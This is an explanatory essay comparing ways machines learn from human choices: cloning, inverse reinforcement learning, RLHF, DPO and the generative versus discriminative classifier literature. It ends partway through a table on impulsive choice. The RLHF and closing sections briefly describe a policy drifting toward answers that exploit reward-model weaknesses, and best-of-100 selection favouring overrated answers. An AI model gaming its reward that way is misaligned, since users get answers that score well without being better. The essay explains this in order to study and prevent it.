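# Modelling what people want versus fitting their preferences directly

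## How machines learn from people's choices

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from people's choices. Those choices may be actions, such as how a driver steers round a bend, or judgments of the system's own output, such as which of two answers is better. Engineers use people's choices because most goals are hard to write down. For example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is not clear what formula, computed from a robot's sensor readings, would reward it only for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

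A designer can use people's choices in two ways. One is to build an explicit model of what people want and have the system act on it. The other is to adjust the system's behaviour until it fits their choices, without separately modelling what they want. Which is better depends on how much data each method needs, how much worse it performs when its assumptions are wrong, and how well it handles situations the data did not cover.

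### Demonstrations and comparisons

The data come in two main forms, demonstrations and comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student who asks a chatbot how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. For a demonstration, a person writes a good answer, which tells the student to acknowledge the delay politely, give a reason and name a new date. For a comparison, a person sees that answer next to a ruder one ("Just say you were busy") and marks the polite one as better.

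Demonstrations usually take more effort to provide than comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is also seldom a single correct text to copy. Comparisons can also be used to teach tasks that people can recognise but not perform. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's judgements on video clips one or two seconds long. However, each comparison carries less information than a demonstration. In the small grid world that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use as an illustration in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, one demonstration rules out more candidate goals than one comparison.

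The system learns either a policy or a reward model from such data. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that scores responses or outcomes by how much it predicts people will favour them. Because a reward model only produces scores, a system that has learned one still needs a further step to choose actions.

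### The Bradley–Terry rule

To get from comparisons to scores, a designer has to assume something about how scores give rise to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry rule. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It reads:

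P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the rule predicts that the person will pick A about 73 times in 100. If the two scores were equal, it would predict that the person is equally likely to pick either answer.

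The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both changes no prediction, so comparisons can never determine the zero point of the scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons kept out of its training data and by the behaviour it leads to, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute amount of value.

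The rule also commits the designer to a single consistent ranking. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with its own probability. When the rule holds, nine free numbers determine all 45 probabilities (ten scores, less one because the zero point is arbitrary). The rule fails when preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, because no set of scores can reproduce that pattern, as Fang and colleagues note.

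This formula implies a simple theory of how people choose. Zeng and colleagues describe a standard derivation in which a person perceives the reward of each option plus some random noise, then picks the option that looks better. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry rule. On this reading, the person's errors are random, common when two options are close in value and rare when the options are far apart. The rule does not allow for someone who errs in the same direction every time.

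### Four methods

*Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning of a policy from a person's recorded actions. The designer collects pairs of situations and actions, then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace it to ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s whose designers trained it to mimic human drivers. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on human-written answers is much the same procedure. With unlimited data, a flexible enough policy reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of responses, including bad ones.

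*Inverse reinforcement learning* also starts from demonstrations, but infers the reward that the demonstrator appears to be pursuing. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how a driver trades off several aims. They assume the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and use the demonstrations to learn the task under that assumption. The standing difficulty is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good.

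*Two-stage RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first uses the Bradley–Terry rule to fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then trains a policy by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for an initial round of cloning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning needed no human labels because the reward model supplied the scores.

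The training in the second stage usually maximises

average reward − β × (distance of the policy from a reference policy),

where the reference is typically the cloned model, the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how strongly the penalty bites. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift to responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model and are no better for the user. It is also worth being clear about whose wants such a reward model captures. Ouyang and colleagues say that they fitted the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in any broader sense.

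*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the score r(x, y) in the Bradley–Terry rule with

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

which measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference policy did; an algebraic link between each reward and its best policy justifies the swap. Fitting this expression to the comparisons trains the policy in one step, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The subtitle of the paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Some writers count DPO as a kind of RLHF, as Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, mention, which is why the words "two-stage" matter.

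| Method | Data | What the designer fits to the choices | Where the policy comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | A policy | The fit itself |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | A reward | Planning or training on the reward |
| Two-stage RLHF | Comparisons | A reward model | Reinforcement learning on the reward model |
| DPO | Comparisons | A policy | The fit itself |

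### How much each method models

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) sorts these methods by their training signal, their output and their assumptions about the human. The table covers signal and output. The assumptions differ by degree, so it helps to order the methods from the least modelling of the human to the most.

Methods at the low end learn only a policy. Behavioural cloning does not model why the person acted, so the designer has to assume that the recorded actions are worth copying. Carroll gives an example where they are not: nobody wants an artificial agent to crave coffee in the morning because the person it learned from does. DPO belongs here because it also produces only a policy, but the formula it fits still contains the Bradley–Terry rule, which assumes that a single score for each response explains the person's choices.

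Further up comes a reward with a simple choice rule. Two-stage RLHF and most inverse reinforcement learning sit at this level. Jeon and colleagues show how much one such rule can cover. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, with

P(choice) proportional to e^(β × reward of the choice).

Here β stands for how rational the person is (it is a different quantity from the penalty weight in RLHF, which is customarily written with the same letter). At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry rule. A demonstration is a choice from all the courses of action the person could have shown. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, between stopping it and letting it carry on. Given this model of how rewards lead to choices, the designer can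 use Bayes' rule to turn the probability of a choice given a reward into the probability of a reward given the choice. If the designer has misjudged which options the person was choosing from, the inferred reward may be wrong as well.

Designers often model human error in more detail. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05, which never rises above 95% however much the two clips differ in reward. They reason that raters make mistakes at some constant rate, even when the right answer is obvious. Other researchers give each rater a separate β. Liu and colleagues consider even this restrictive, because the same rater may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others, and they describe models in which β varies with the type of prompt.

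A full human model explicitly describes how a person's values, beliefs, limits and errors together produce the choices observed. Suppose a commuter always takes the slower of two roads home. The commuter may like the view, or may never have heard of the faster road. A reward with a simple choice rule can represent this behaviour only as a higher score for the slow road. A full human model represents what the commuter likes separately from what the commuter believes, so it gives different predictions for what the commuter will do once a friend mentions the faster road. Carroll says human shortcomings are very difficult to model, whether designers specify them by hand or have the system learn them, because there is no way to check whether the resulting model is correct.

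### Generative and discriminative learning

Statisticians draw a similar, older distinction between generative and discriminative learning. A generative spam filter models messages and their labels together. It learns what spam looks like, what ordinary mail looks like and how common each is, then uses Bayes' rule to predict the label of a new message. A discriminative filter models only how the label depends on the message, not what a typical spam message contains.

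In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan compare the two approaches using what they call a generative–discriminative pair, which is one family of models fitted by two different criteria. Their main pair is naive Bayes and logistic regression. Training naive Bayes on the email problem means counting how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Training logistic regression means adjusting a weight for each word until the weighted sum predicts the labels well. Ng and Jordan also cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly rather than solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. This advice could easily be read as an argument for fitting a policy directly, without modelling human values.

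The analogy is loose, however, because a Bradley–Terry reward model is itself fitted discriminatively. The designer takes the prompt and the two answers as given and models only which answer the person picked. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fitting is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Logistic regression is the discriminative method in Ng and Jordan's pair. DPO minimises the same sort of loss with a different expression for the score. So although two-stage RLHF fits a reward model first and DPO fits the policy directly, both fit preferences discriminatively.

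Bayesian inference of a reward, as Jeon and colleagues describe it, is closer to generative learning, because the designer specifies how values produce choices and then infers the values from the choices. But the model does not describe which situations and options arise, and the hidden quantity is a reward, whereas in the email program it was a label. Theorems about naive Bayes therefore do not automatically apply to reward models, and each step in extending them has to be justified.

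Current work on language models also uses "generative" in another sense, which adds to the confusion. A "generative reward model" writes out a critique or judgement before it predicts which answer people will prefer; *RightDiff* (2026) uses the term this way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) contrasts such models with "discriminative" ones, which output a single number. This distinction concerns the form of the output and has little to do with whether anyone has modelled how inputs and labels arise together.

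### An invented example

The following example is invented to make the arguments concrete. For each of 20 questions, a user chooses between two answers from an assistant, a long correct one and a short wrong one. The user can check which answer is right for the ten easy questions, but not for the ten hard ones.

| | Picks the long correct answer | Picks the short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easy questions, user can check | 8 | 2 |
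| 10 hard questions, user cannot check | 2 | 8 |

Then the user gets a new tool for checking answers to hard questions as well. None of the 20 comparisons involved a hard question whose answer the user could check. The assistant must now decide whether to give a long correct answer or a short wrong one to the next hard question.

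## What is known about generative and discriminative learning

Statisticians have compared generative and discriminative learning since at least the 1970s, mostly on classification problems such as spam filtering, where mistakes are easy to count. Their results are a good place to look for a theory of when a fuller model is worth building, although classification is simpler than learning from people's choices.

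### Vapnik's advice

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) presents solving a problem directly as a principle for working with limited data. A spam filter, for example, only has to decide whether a message is spam. A full description of spam and ordinary mail would be enough to make that decision, but it would also include information the filter doesn't need, such as which two words most often occur together in spam. Vapnik objects that learning the full description takes far more data. Estimating a probability distribution is in general an ill-posed problem, meaning that a small error in the data can cause a large error in the estimate.

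Vapnik gives the example of sorting items into two groups, where each item has n measurements and each group follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The ideal rule has n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, or 501,500 for 1,000 measurements. Modelling the groups to find these coefficients requires estimating and inverting two n × n covariance matrices, which describe how the measurements vary together. Inverting a poorly estimated matrix can greatly magnify its errors, so this approach seldom succeeds when n is large. Practitioners usually settle for a linear rule, which has only about n coefficients.

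In *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik also describes the choice as between identifying an unknown function and imitating it. Classical statisticians try to identify the function that produced the data. In Vapnik's theory, the goal is only to predict about as well as the best available function would. In these terms, a designer who fits a policy directly to people's choices is imitating the function that produced them, while one who builds a full human model is trying to identify it.

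### Ng and Jordan's comparison

Ng and Jordan examined the belief, widespread in 2001, that the direct approach is almost always better. They compared naive Bayes with logistic regression because the two use the same kind of rule. Both methods give every word a weight, add the weights of the words in a message to a constant, and predict spam if the total is above zero, but they calculate the weights differently.

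Naive Bayes gets each weight from counts. If "winner" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail, it is ten times as common in spam, so its presence adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the total. Adding the weights is correct only if words occur independently within spam and within ordinary mail, which is the "naive" assumption. Logistic regression does not need this assumption, because it chooses all the weights together.

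Suppose that "wire" and "transfer" nearly always appear together. Naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence, however much data it has, whereas logistic regression can give each of them half the weight. Ng and Jordan prove more generally that the asymptotic error of logistic regression, meaning the error that remains with unlimited data, is never higher than that of naive Bayes. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the linear rule that makes the fewest mistakes. Naive Bayes also produces a linear rule, so it cannot do better. The two methods have the same asymptotic error if the words really are independent.

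This proof applies only to a version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of mistakes. Practitioners nearly always minimise the logistic loss instead, because it is smoother and much easier to compute with. Ng and Jordan mostly ignore the difference.

The methods also differ in how many examples they need to get close to their asymptotic errors. Logistic regression needs a number roughly proportional to n, the number of features (here, words). A linear rule with n adjustable weights can typically match any labelling of n messages, even a random one, so a perfect fit to fewer than n training messages is no evidence that the rule will work on new mail. Ng and Jordan use a standard bound from Vapnik's theory, under which the excess over the asymptotic error shrinks roughly as √(n/m), where m is the number of examples.

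Naive Bayes can need far fewer examples because it estimates each frequency separately. With 1,000 words and two kinds of mail, there are 2,000 frequencies to estimate. By a standard inequality, the chance that a frequency estimated from k messages is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02k). This bound shrinks so fast as k grows that adding it up over all 2,000 estimates still gives a small total. About 565 messages of each kind are enough for a 95% chance that all 2,000 estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. For a million words, about 910 of each kind are enough, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of words.

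However, accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate predictions. Naive Bayes adds up one term for each word, so the errors add up too. If each of 1,000 terms is off by 0.01, the total could be off by 10, and the prediction is safe only if the correct total is further from zero than that. Ng and Jordan therefore impose several conditions:

- Spam and ordinary mail must both be reasonably common.
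- No word's frequency in either kind of mail may be too close to 0 or 1.
- At least a fixed share of the words must differ noticeably in frequency between the two kinds, so that the typical total grows in proportion to n.
- The total must not vary too much from message to message. Independence between words would ensure this, but weaker conditions are enough.

Real email fits these conditions poorly. Most words in a large vocabulary appear in almost no messages, and if only 20 words out of many thousands distinguish spam from ordinary mail, the theorem doesn't guarantee that log n examples are enough. Naive Bayes can therefore learn from log n examples in favourable cases, and Ng and Jordan say only that it "may".

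They then ran both methods on 15 public datasets, eight with continuous measurements and seven with discrete ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes was generally ahead when the training set was small, and logistic regression generally caught up or overtook it as the set grew. Ng and Jordan call these the two regimes of performance. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, which they attribute mainly to the datasets being too small.

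Vapnik meant his advice for limited data, which is also where Ng and Jordan found the indirect method ahead. The two positions are compatible because modelling everything can be easier than modelling one thing if the designer makes strong enough simplifying assumptions. In Vapnik's example, the designer has to estimate covariance matrices with about a million distinct entries in total. Naive Bayes needs only two numbers per word because the designer assumes that the words do not vary together.

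### A worked crossover

Some invented numbers show how the two regimes arise. Suppose there are 1,000 features. The generative method has an asymptotic error of 15% and the discriminative method has one of 10%, and with m examples their errors are

generative: 0.15 + 0.1√(ln n / m)

discriminative: 0.10 + 0.1√(n / m).

These formulas have the general shape of Ng and Jordan's bounds in a case that favours the generative method, but omit a logarithmic factor from the discriminative bound. They also treat upper bounds on the error as equalities, so the real curves could lie well below these and cross somewhere else.

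| Examples (m) | Generative error | Discriminative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 41.6% |
| 1,000 | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| 3,360 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 15.3% | 13.2% |
| 100,000 | 15.1% | 11.0% |

With 100 examples the generative method is already close to the best it will ever do, while the discriminative method is little better than tossing a coin. The curves cross near 3,360 examples. Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossing point in general:

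m = ( 0.1(√n − √(ln n)) / gap )²,

where the gap is the difference between the asymptotic errors, here 0.05. Because the gap is squared, halving it to 0.025 quadruples the crossing point to about 13,450 examples. If the gap were 0.5, the curves would cross at about 34 examples, and hardly anyone would notice that the generative method had ever been ahead. With no gap they would never cross. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the crossing point, to about 7,040.

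The gap measures how much harm the generative method's assumptions do once data are plentiful. Designers seldom know this in advance, so the formula is more useful for explaining why experiments disagree than for choosing a method.

### When the generative model is right

Efron (1975) compared logistic regression with a generative method, normal discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to each class. Efron assumed that the data follow such distributions, in which case logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needs one and a half to two times as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

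That saving is real but tiny next to the difference between n and log n. Ng and Jordan attribute the discrepancy to the version of the method that Efron studied, which estimates a full covariance matrix. With fewer than about n examples, the estimated matrix cannot be inverted, so the method cannot learn from log n examples. Their own version assumes that the features vary independently within each class. This suggests that most of the saving in their theorem comes from the independence assumption rather than from modelling the inputs.

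Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, isolate the effect of modelling the inputs by comparing generative and discriminative fits of the same family of models. In their smallest example, the input x and the label y are each 0 or 1, and the same two parameters determine both how common each input is and how the label depends on it. The generative fit learns more about the parameters from each example because it also uses how common each input is, which the discriminative fit ignores. When the model is correct, the average excess error after m examples is about 0.75/m for the generative fit and 1/m for the discriminative one, so the discriminative fit needs a third more examples to do equally well.

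Liang and Jordan prove that for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models, the generative fit's variance is at least as low as the discriminative fit's if the model is correct. Lower variance means that the estimates depend less on which examples happened to be in the training set.

### When the generative model is wrong

The generative fit benefits from the link between the inputs and the labels, so it does worse if the model gets that link wrong. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it cannot represent the truth. A generative fit of such a model has to compromise, and it may describe the inputs better but predict the labels worse, even though only the labels matter to the user.

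Liang and Jordan find that when the model is misspecified, a generative fit converges to worse parameters than a discriminative fit, however much data it has, and its prediction error approaches its limit more slowly. Prediction error is shaped like a bowl, with the best available parameters at the bottom. A discriminative fit converges to the bottom because it minimises the same quantity that Liang and Jordan use to score the predictions. The bowl is nearly flat there, so a near miss adds very little error, and the extra error above the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. A generative fit converges to a point some way up the side, where a miss of the same size adds more error, and the extra error above its limit generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. With a hundred times as much data, the discriminative fit's extra error falls by a factor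 of 100 and the generative fit's by a factor of 10.

Liang and Jordan tested this on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their model assumes that each word depends only on its own tag and that each tag is directly linked only to its neighbours, which is plainly untrue of English. After training on 38,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the discriminative fit tagged 95.6% of the words in new sentences correctly, and the generative fit 93.5%. They then used the fitted generative model to produce artificial sentences, so its assumptions were true of them. On these sentences the generative fit did better, tagging 89.8% of the words correctly, compared with 87.9% for the discriminative fit.

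This evidence is unusually clean, because the features and the task stayed the same while the truth of the model's assumptions changed. However, the artificial training set had only 1,000 sentences, and a small training set would tend to help the generative fit anyway.

The theory also overstates the harm done by small errors in the model. It describes what happens as m grows without limit, when even a trivial misspecification eventually makes the generative fit worse than the discriminative one. Liang and Jordan expect a generative fit of a slightly wrong model to remain better at moderate sample sizes. This matches the worked example, where a smaller gap moves the crossing point to a larger m.

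### Doubts about the two regimes

The strongest criticism of Ng and Jordan concerns their choice of the two classifiers they compared. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, point out that naive Bayes differs from logistic regression both in modelling the inputs and in assuming that the features are independent within each class. A generative method can produce a linear rule without assuming independence, as Efron's version does. So a result about naive Bayes may be due to the independence assumption, and may not hold for generative methods in general.

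Xue and Titterington reran the experiments on the same 15 datasets. For the eight continuous ones, they compared logistic regression with two forms of discriminant analysis, one that assumes independence and one that estimates the full covariance matrix. They saw two regimes in all eight datasets with the independence assumption and in six with the full matrix. Once the training set was large, the full-matrix version did about as well as logistic regression. They used naive Bayes on the seven discrete datasets and saw two regimes in only three.

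Xue and Titterington also found a crossover between the two generative methods. The version that assumes independence did better on small training sets, and the full version did better on large ones. Since both methods are generative, the obvious explanation is that the first makes stronger assumptions and has fewer quantities to estimate. They mention that other researchers found a similar crossover between logistic regression and decision trees, which are not a generative–discriminative pair either. Logistic regression did better with little data and trees did better with more. Much of what Ng and Jordan observed is probably due to the same difference between rigid and flexible methods.

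Some of the criticism is weaker. The four discrete datasets without two regimes had between 24 and 277 usable records, so Ng and Jordan's explanation that the data ran out is still plausible. Xue and Titterington plotted results only for training sets with more examples than features, because logistic regression cannot reliably estimate all its weights from fewer. That excludes the range where the theory predicts the biggest lead for naive Bayes. They also simulated 16 datasets. When the data matched a generative method's assumptions, that method was best throughout. When the data badly violated them, logistic regression was generally better, with no convincing sign that the generative methods converged faster. But each simulated item had only two features, and n and log n hardly differ when n is 2.

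*Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) reran Ng and Jordan's comparison on six of the same datasets while testing a hybrid of the two methods, and got curves of the same general shape.

Xue and Titterington conclude that there is no generally correct criterion for choosing between generative and discriminative learning on real data. They say the choice depends on whether the designer has more confidence in a model of how the label depends on the input or in a model of the input and label together. This is a fair reading of the evidence up to 2008, but it gives the designer little help in judging that confidence.

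### Tests on modern models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extend Ng and Jordan's theorem to more than two classes. They also replace its unrealistic version of logistic regression with the one people use, which minimises the logistic loss. For any fixed number of classes, naive Bayes still needs on the order of log n examples and logistic regression on the order of n, where n is the number of features. The conditions are similar to those of the original theorem. For any two classes, the total difference across features must grow in proportion to n, and the evidence must not vary too much from one item to the next.

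The researchers tested the theorem on image recognition. They used a large vision model, pretrained on many images, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and trained only a simple classifier on top. Naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster than logistic regression in every setting, but two regimes appeared only when the vision model had learned from labelled images rather than unlabelled ones. Fast convergence does not help much if the method converges to a poor result, as in the large-gap case of the worked example.

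Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, moved the comparison to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In 2,835 runs, they trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, using training sets of 128 examples upwards and networks of 1, 6 and 12 layers. Their discriminative classifier predicts the label from the text. One of their generative classifiers is given the label first and then predicts the text word by word. To classify a new text, it tries each label and picks the one that makes the text most probable. Another, a diffusion model, learns to restore masked words and labels.

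| Network | Small training sets | Large training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All methods close to random | Discriminative best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Discriminative overtakes diffusion |
| 12 layers | Both generative methods beat discriminative | Masked language model best |

The six-layer results match Ng and Jordan's pattern. In one-layer networks, the generative methods had no early lead, perhaps because a network that small cannot learn to model text. With twelve layers and plenty of data, a masked language model did best, which goes against the older expectation that discriminative methods do best whenever data are plentiful. A masked language model learns to fill in missing words, and it treats the label as another missing word. Kasa and colleagues call it pseudo-generative because it models parts of the text without giving a proper probability for the whole. They suggest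 that filling in words acts as extra training that helps with the label, provided the network is large enough to do both.

One of their comparisons comes close to a true generative-discriminative pair. They moved the label in the word-by-word model from before the text to after it. The architecture and data stayed the same, but the model now predicted the text and then the label from the text. The label-first version was generally more accurate and less erratic with little data, while the label-last version was generally better with a lot. So a form of the two regimes also appears in large networks, even though they don't make the independence assumption behind Ng and Jordan's theorem.

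The most accurate method did not always give the most trustworthy probabilities. On a dataset of film reviews graded from very negative to very positive, the discriminative classifier's confidence matched its accuracy well at every training set size, while the masked language model's did so only with a lot of data. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry rule also predicts probabilities, so accuracy alone would be a poor way to choose between methods there too.

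### What carries over to learning from preferences

The general trade-off should also apply to learning preferences. An assumption about people can substitute for data if it is roughly right, but if it is wrong, more data of the same kind may not correct the error. Take the user who picked long correct answers to easy questions and short wrong answers to hard ones. If a designer assumes that this user wants correct answers but cannot always recognise them, the 20 comparisons are enough to predict what the user will choose once the new checking tool is available. If the user just likes short answers to hard questions, that prediction is wrong, and another thousand comparisons made without the tool would not reveal the mistake.

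Liang and Jordan's point about aiming at the right target also applies to preference learning, but it supports direct fitting less clearly there. In their setting, the discriminative fit has an advantage under misspecification because it minimises the same error that is used to evaluate it. In preference learning, the designer fits people's recorded choices, but the aim is a system that does what they want, and the two differ whenever people choose badly. Vapnik's advice is ambiguous for the same reason. Working out what a person values is an unnecessary step if the problem is to predict their choices, but it is the main task if the problem is to serve them, and predicting their choices is then only a means to it.

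Ng and Jordan's log n figure does not carry over to reward models. It depends on estimating every frequency separately, and Liang and Jordan note that this is a peculiarity of naive Bayes, which other generative models need not share. In a reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry rule, the estimated score of an answer depends on the scores of the answers it was compared with, which depend on further comparisons, so the scores have to be estimated together. A designer therefore cannot cite Ng and Jordan to show that modelling a person's values takes exponentially less data than fitting a policy.

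Kasa and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas chatbot developers usually start with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Both a reward model and a DPO policy can start from such a model, so either method may have much of the benefit of modelling the inputs before anyone collects comparisons. These experiments don't show how much of the generative advantage on small datasets would remain with a pretrained model.

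The proof that direct fitting cannot end up worse also assumes that both methods choose from the same set of rules. Naive Bayes and logistic regression both choose from the linear rules, but a full human model and a policy have no common set, because a policy does not represent values, beliefs and errors separately. With unlimited data, either could perform better, depending on which is closer to the truth and how the designer uses it.

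Finally, all these results concern fixed data and a classifier that only classifies. The test messages come from the same source as the training messages, and the filter's decisions do not affect which messages arrive next, so a filter that misclassifies 1% of messages will keep misclassifying 1%. A system that acts on what it has learned can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a reward model badly overrates 1% of possible answers, and the system generates 100 answers independently and gives the user the one with the highest score. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is badly overrated, and overrated answers are the ones the system is most likely to pick.

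## The case for modelling what people want

People's choices depend on what they want, what they know, what they can do and how the world responds. Researchers who favour explicit models argue that what people want is the most stable of these. A driver who moves to a new city takes different roads but still wants to arrive safely and on time. A system that has learned what the driver wants can work out the new routes, whereas a system that has only learned the old routes needs new examples.

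### From inferred rewards to assistance games

Ng and Russell gave this view its best-known form in 2000. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they described the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for inferring a reward from behaviour. They intended the algorithms for passing skills on to machines and for finding out what natural systems such as animals are optimising.

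Stuart Russell and colleagues later proposed the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates them as it observes the person. Both players do better if the machine learns quickly, which gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to ask. Carroll describes the other alignment methods in the survey as special cases of this game.

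An example with invented numbers shows why a machine should ask when it is unsure what a person wants. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that a plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first and the person always answers correctly, the bad plan never happens and the average rises to 6. If the person answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, the average is 6 − 10e, so asking is better than going ahead if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. The same calculation gives the machine a reason to let the person switch it off. A machine that was certain about the reward would gain nothing from asking.

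### Short descriptions

A reward can be much shorter to write down than the behaviour that maximises it. For example, a robot's owner might want it to reach one particular square on a 100 × 100 grid. A table listing one of four moves for each of the 10,000 squares takes 20,000 bits. Naming the goal square takes about 14 bits, and a robot that knows how its moves work can calculate which move to make from each square.

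Short descriptions need less data because there are fewer of them to choose between. Suppose one of N candidate rules is exactly right. By a standard bound in learning theory, (ln N + ln 20)/0.05 examples are enough for 95% confidence that any rule that fits them all is wrong at most 5% of the time. That is about 240 examples for 10,000 possible goals and about 277,000 for 4^10,000 possible tables of moves.

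This comparison overstates the reward's advantage, however, because a policy doesn't have to be stored as a table. It can consist of a goal and a procedure for planning a route to it, so its shortest description is never much longer than the shortest descriptions of the reward, the planning procedure and the environment combined. The advantage is large when the system already has a planning procedure and a model of its environment, because it then only has to learn the goal from the data.

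The length of a description also depends on the concepts available. "Don't be rude" is enough instruction for a system that has the concept of rudeness, but a system without it would need a very long description. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a related idea. They gave each learning agent a fixed set of ratings of how similar different actions were, and had it learn how people score those actions on values such as honesty and fairness. Agents whose similarity ratings were closer to those of humans learned the scores faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on actions they had not seen before. This somewhat supports giving a system human concepts, though the same concepts could also help a directly fitted policy.

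### Doing better than the demonstrator

Carroll thinks learning a reward has a clear advantage over imitation. Once a system has learned a reward, it can outperform the person through ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas imitation needs extra assumptions and ingenuity to do so. Suppose a person chooses between a better and a worse option at each of ten steps, following the Bradley–Terry rule with a score difference of 1. They pick the better option 73% of the time, so they get all ten right only about 4% of the time. A policy that reproduces their behaviour exactly will do no better, but a system that has learned the scores can pick the better option every time.

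But a cloned policy can also get all ten right if it always takes the person's most common action instead of copying how often they take each one, so random errors are a weak reason to learn a reward. The stronger reason is that the best course of action may be one nobody has demonstrated, like the simulated robot's backflip. A system with a reward can search for such actions, although Carroll warns that the same search can greatly magnify small mistakes in the reward.

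### Separating mistakes from wishes

People also repeat mistakes, and a simple choice rule treats a repeated mistake as a preference, as with the commuter's slow road. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, studies how to infer preferences from people with false beliefs and biases. The Future of Life Institute's description of their project gives procrastination, addiction and impulsive behaviour as examples, and adds that people often do not know the causal structure of their environment.

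Suppose that watching another episode of a series at 11 p.m. is worth 10 to a viewer, and being tired at 7 the next morning costs them 30. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impulsiveness, says that people shrink the value of future events in proportion to 1/(1 + k × delay). With k = 1 and the delay in hours, the viewer changes their mind during the evening:

| Time | Felt value of the episode | Felt cost of tiredness | Decision |
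|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | 10/6 ≈ 1.7 | 30/14 ≈ 2.1 | Plan an early night |
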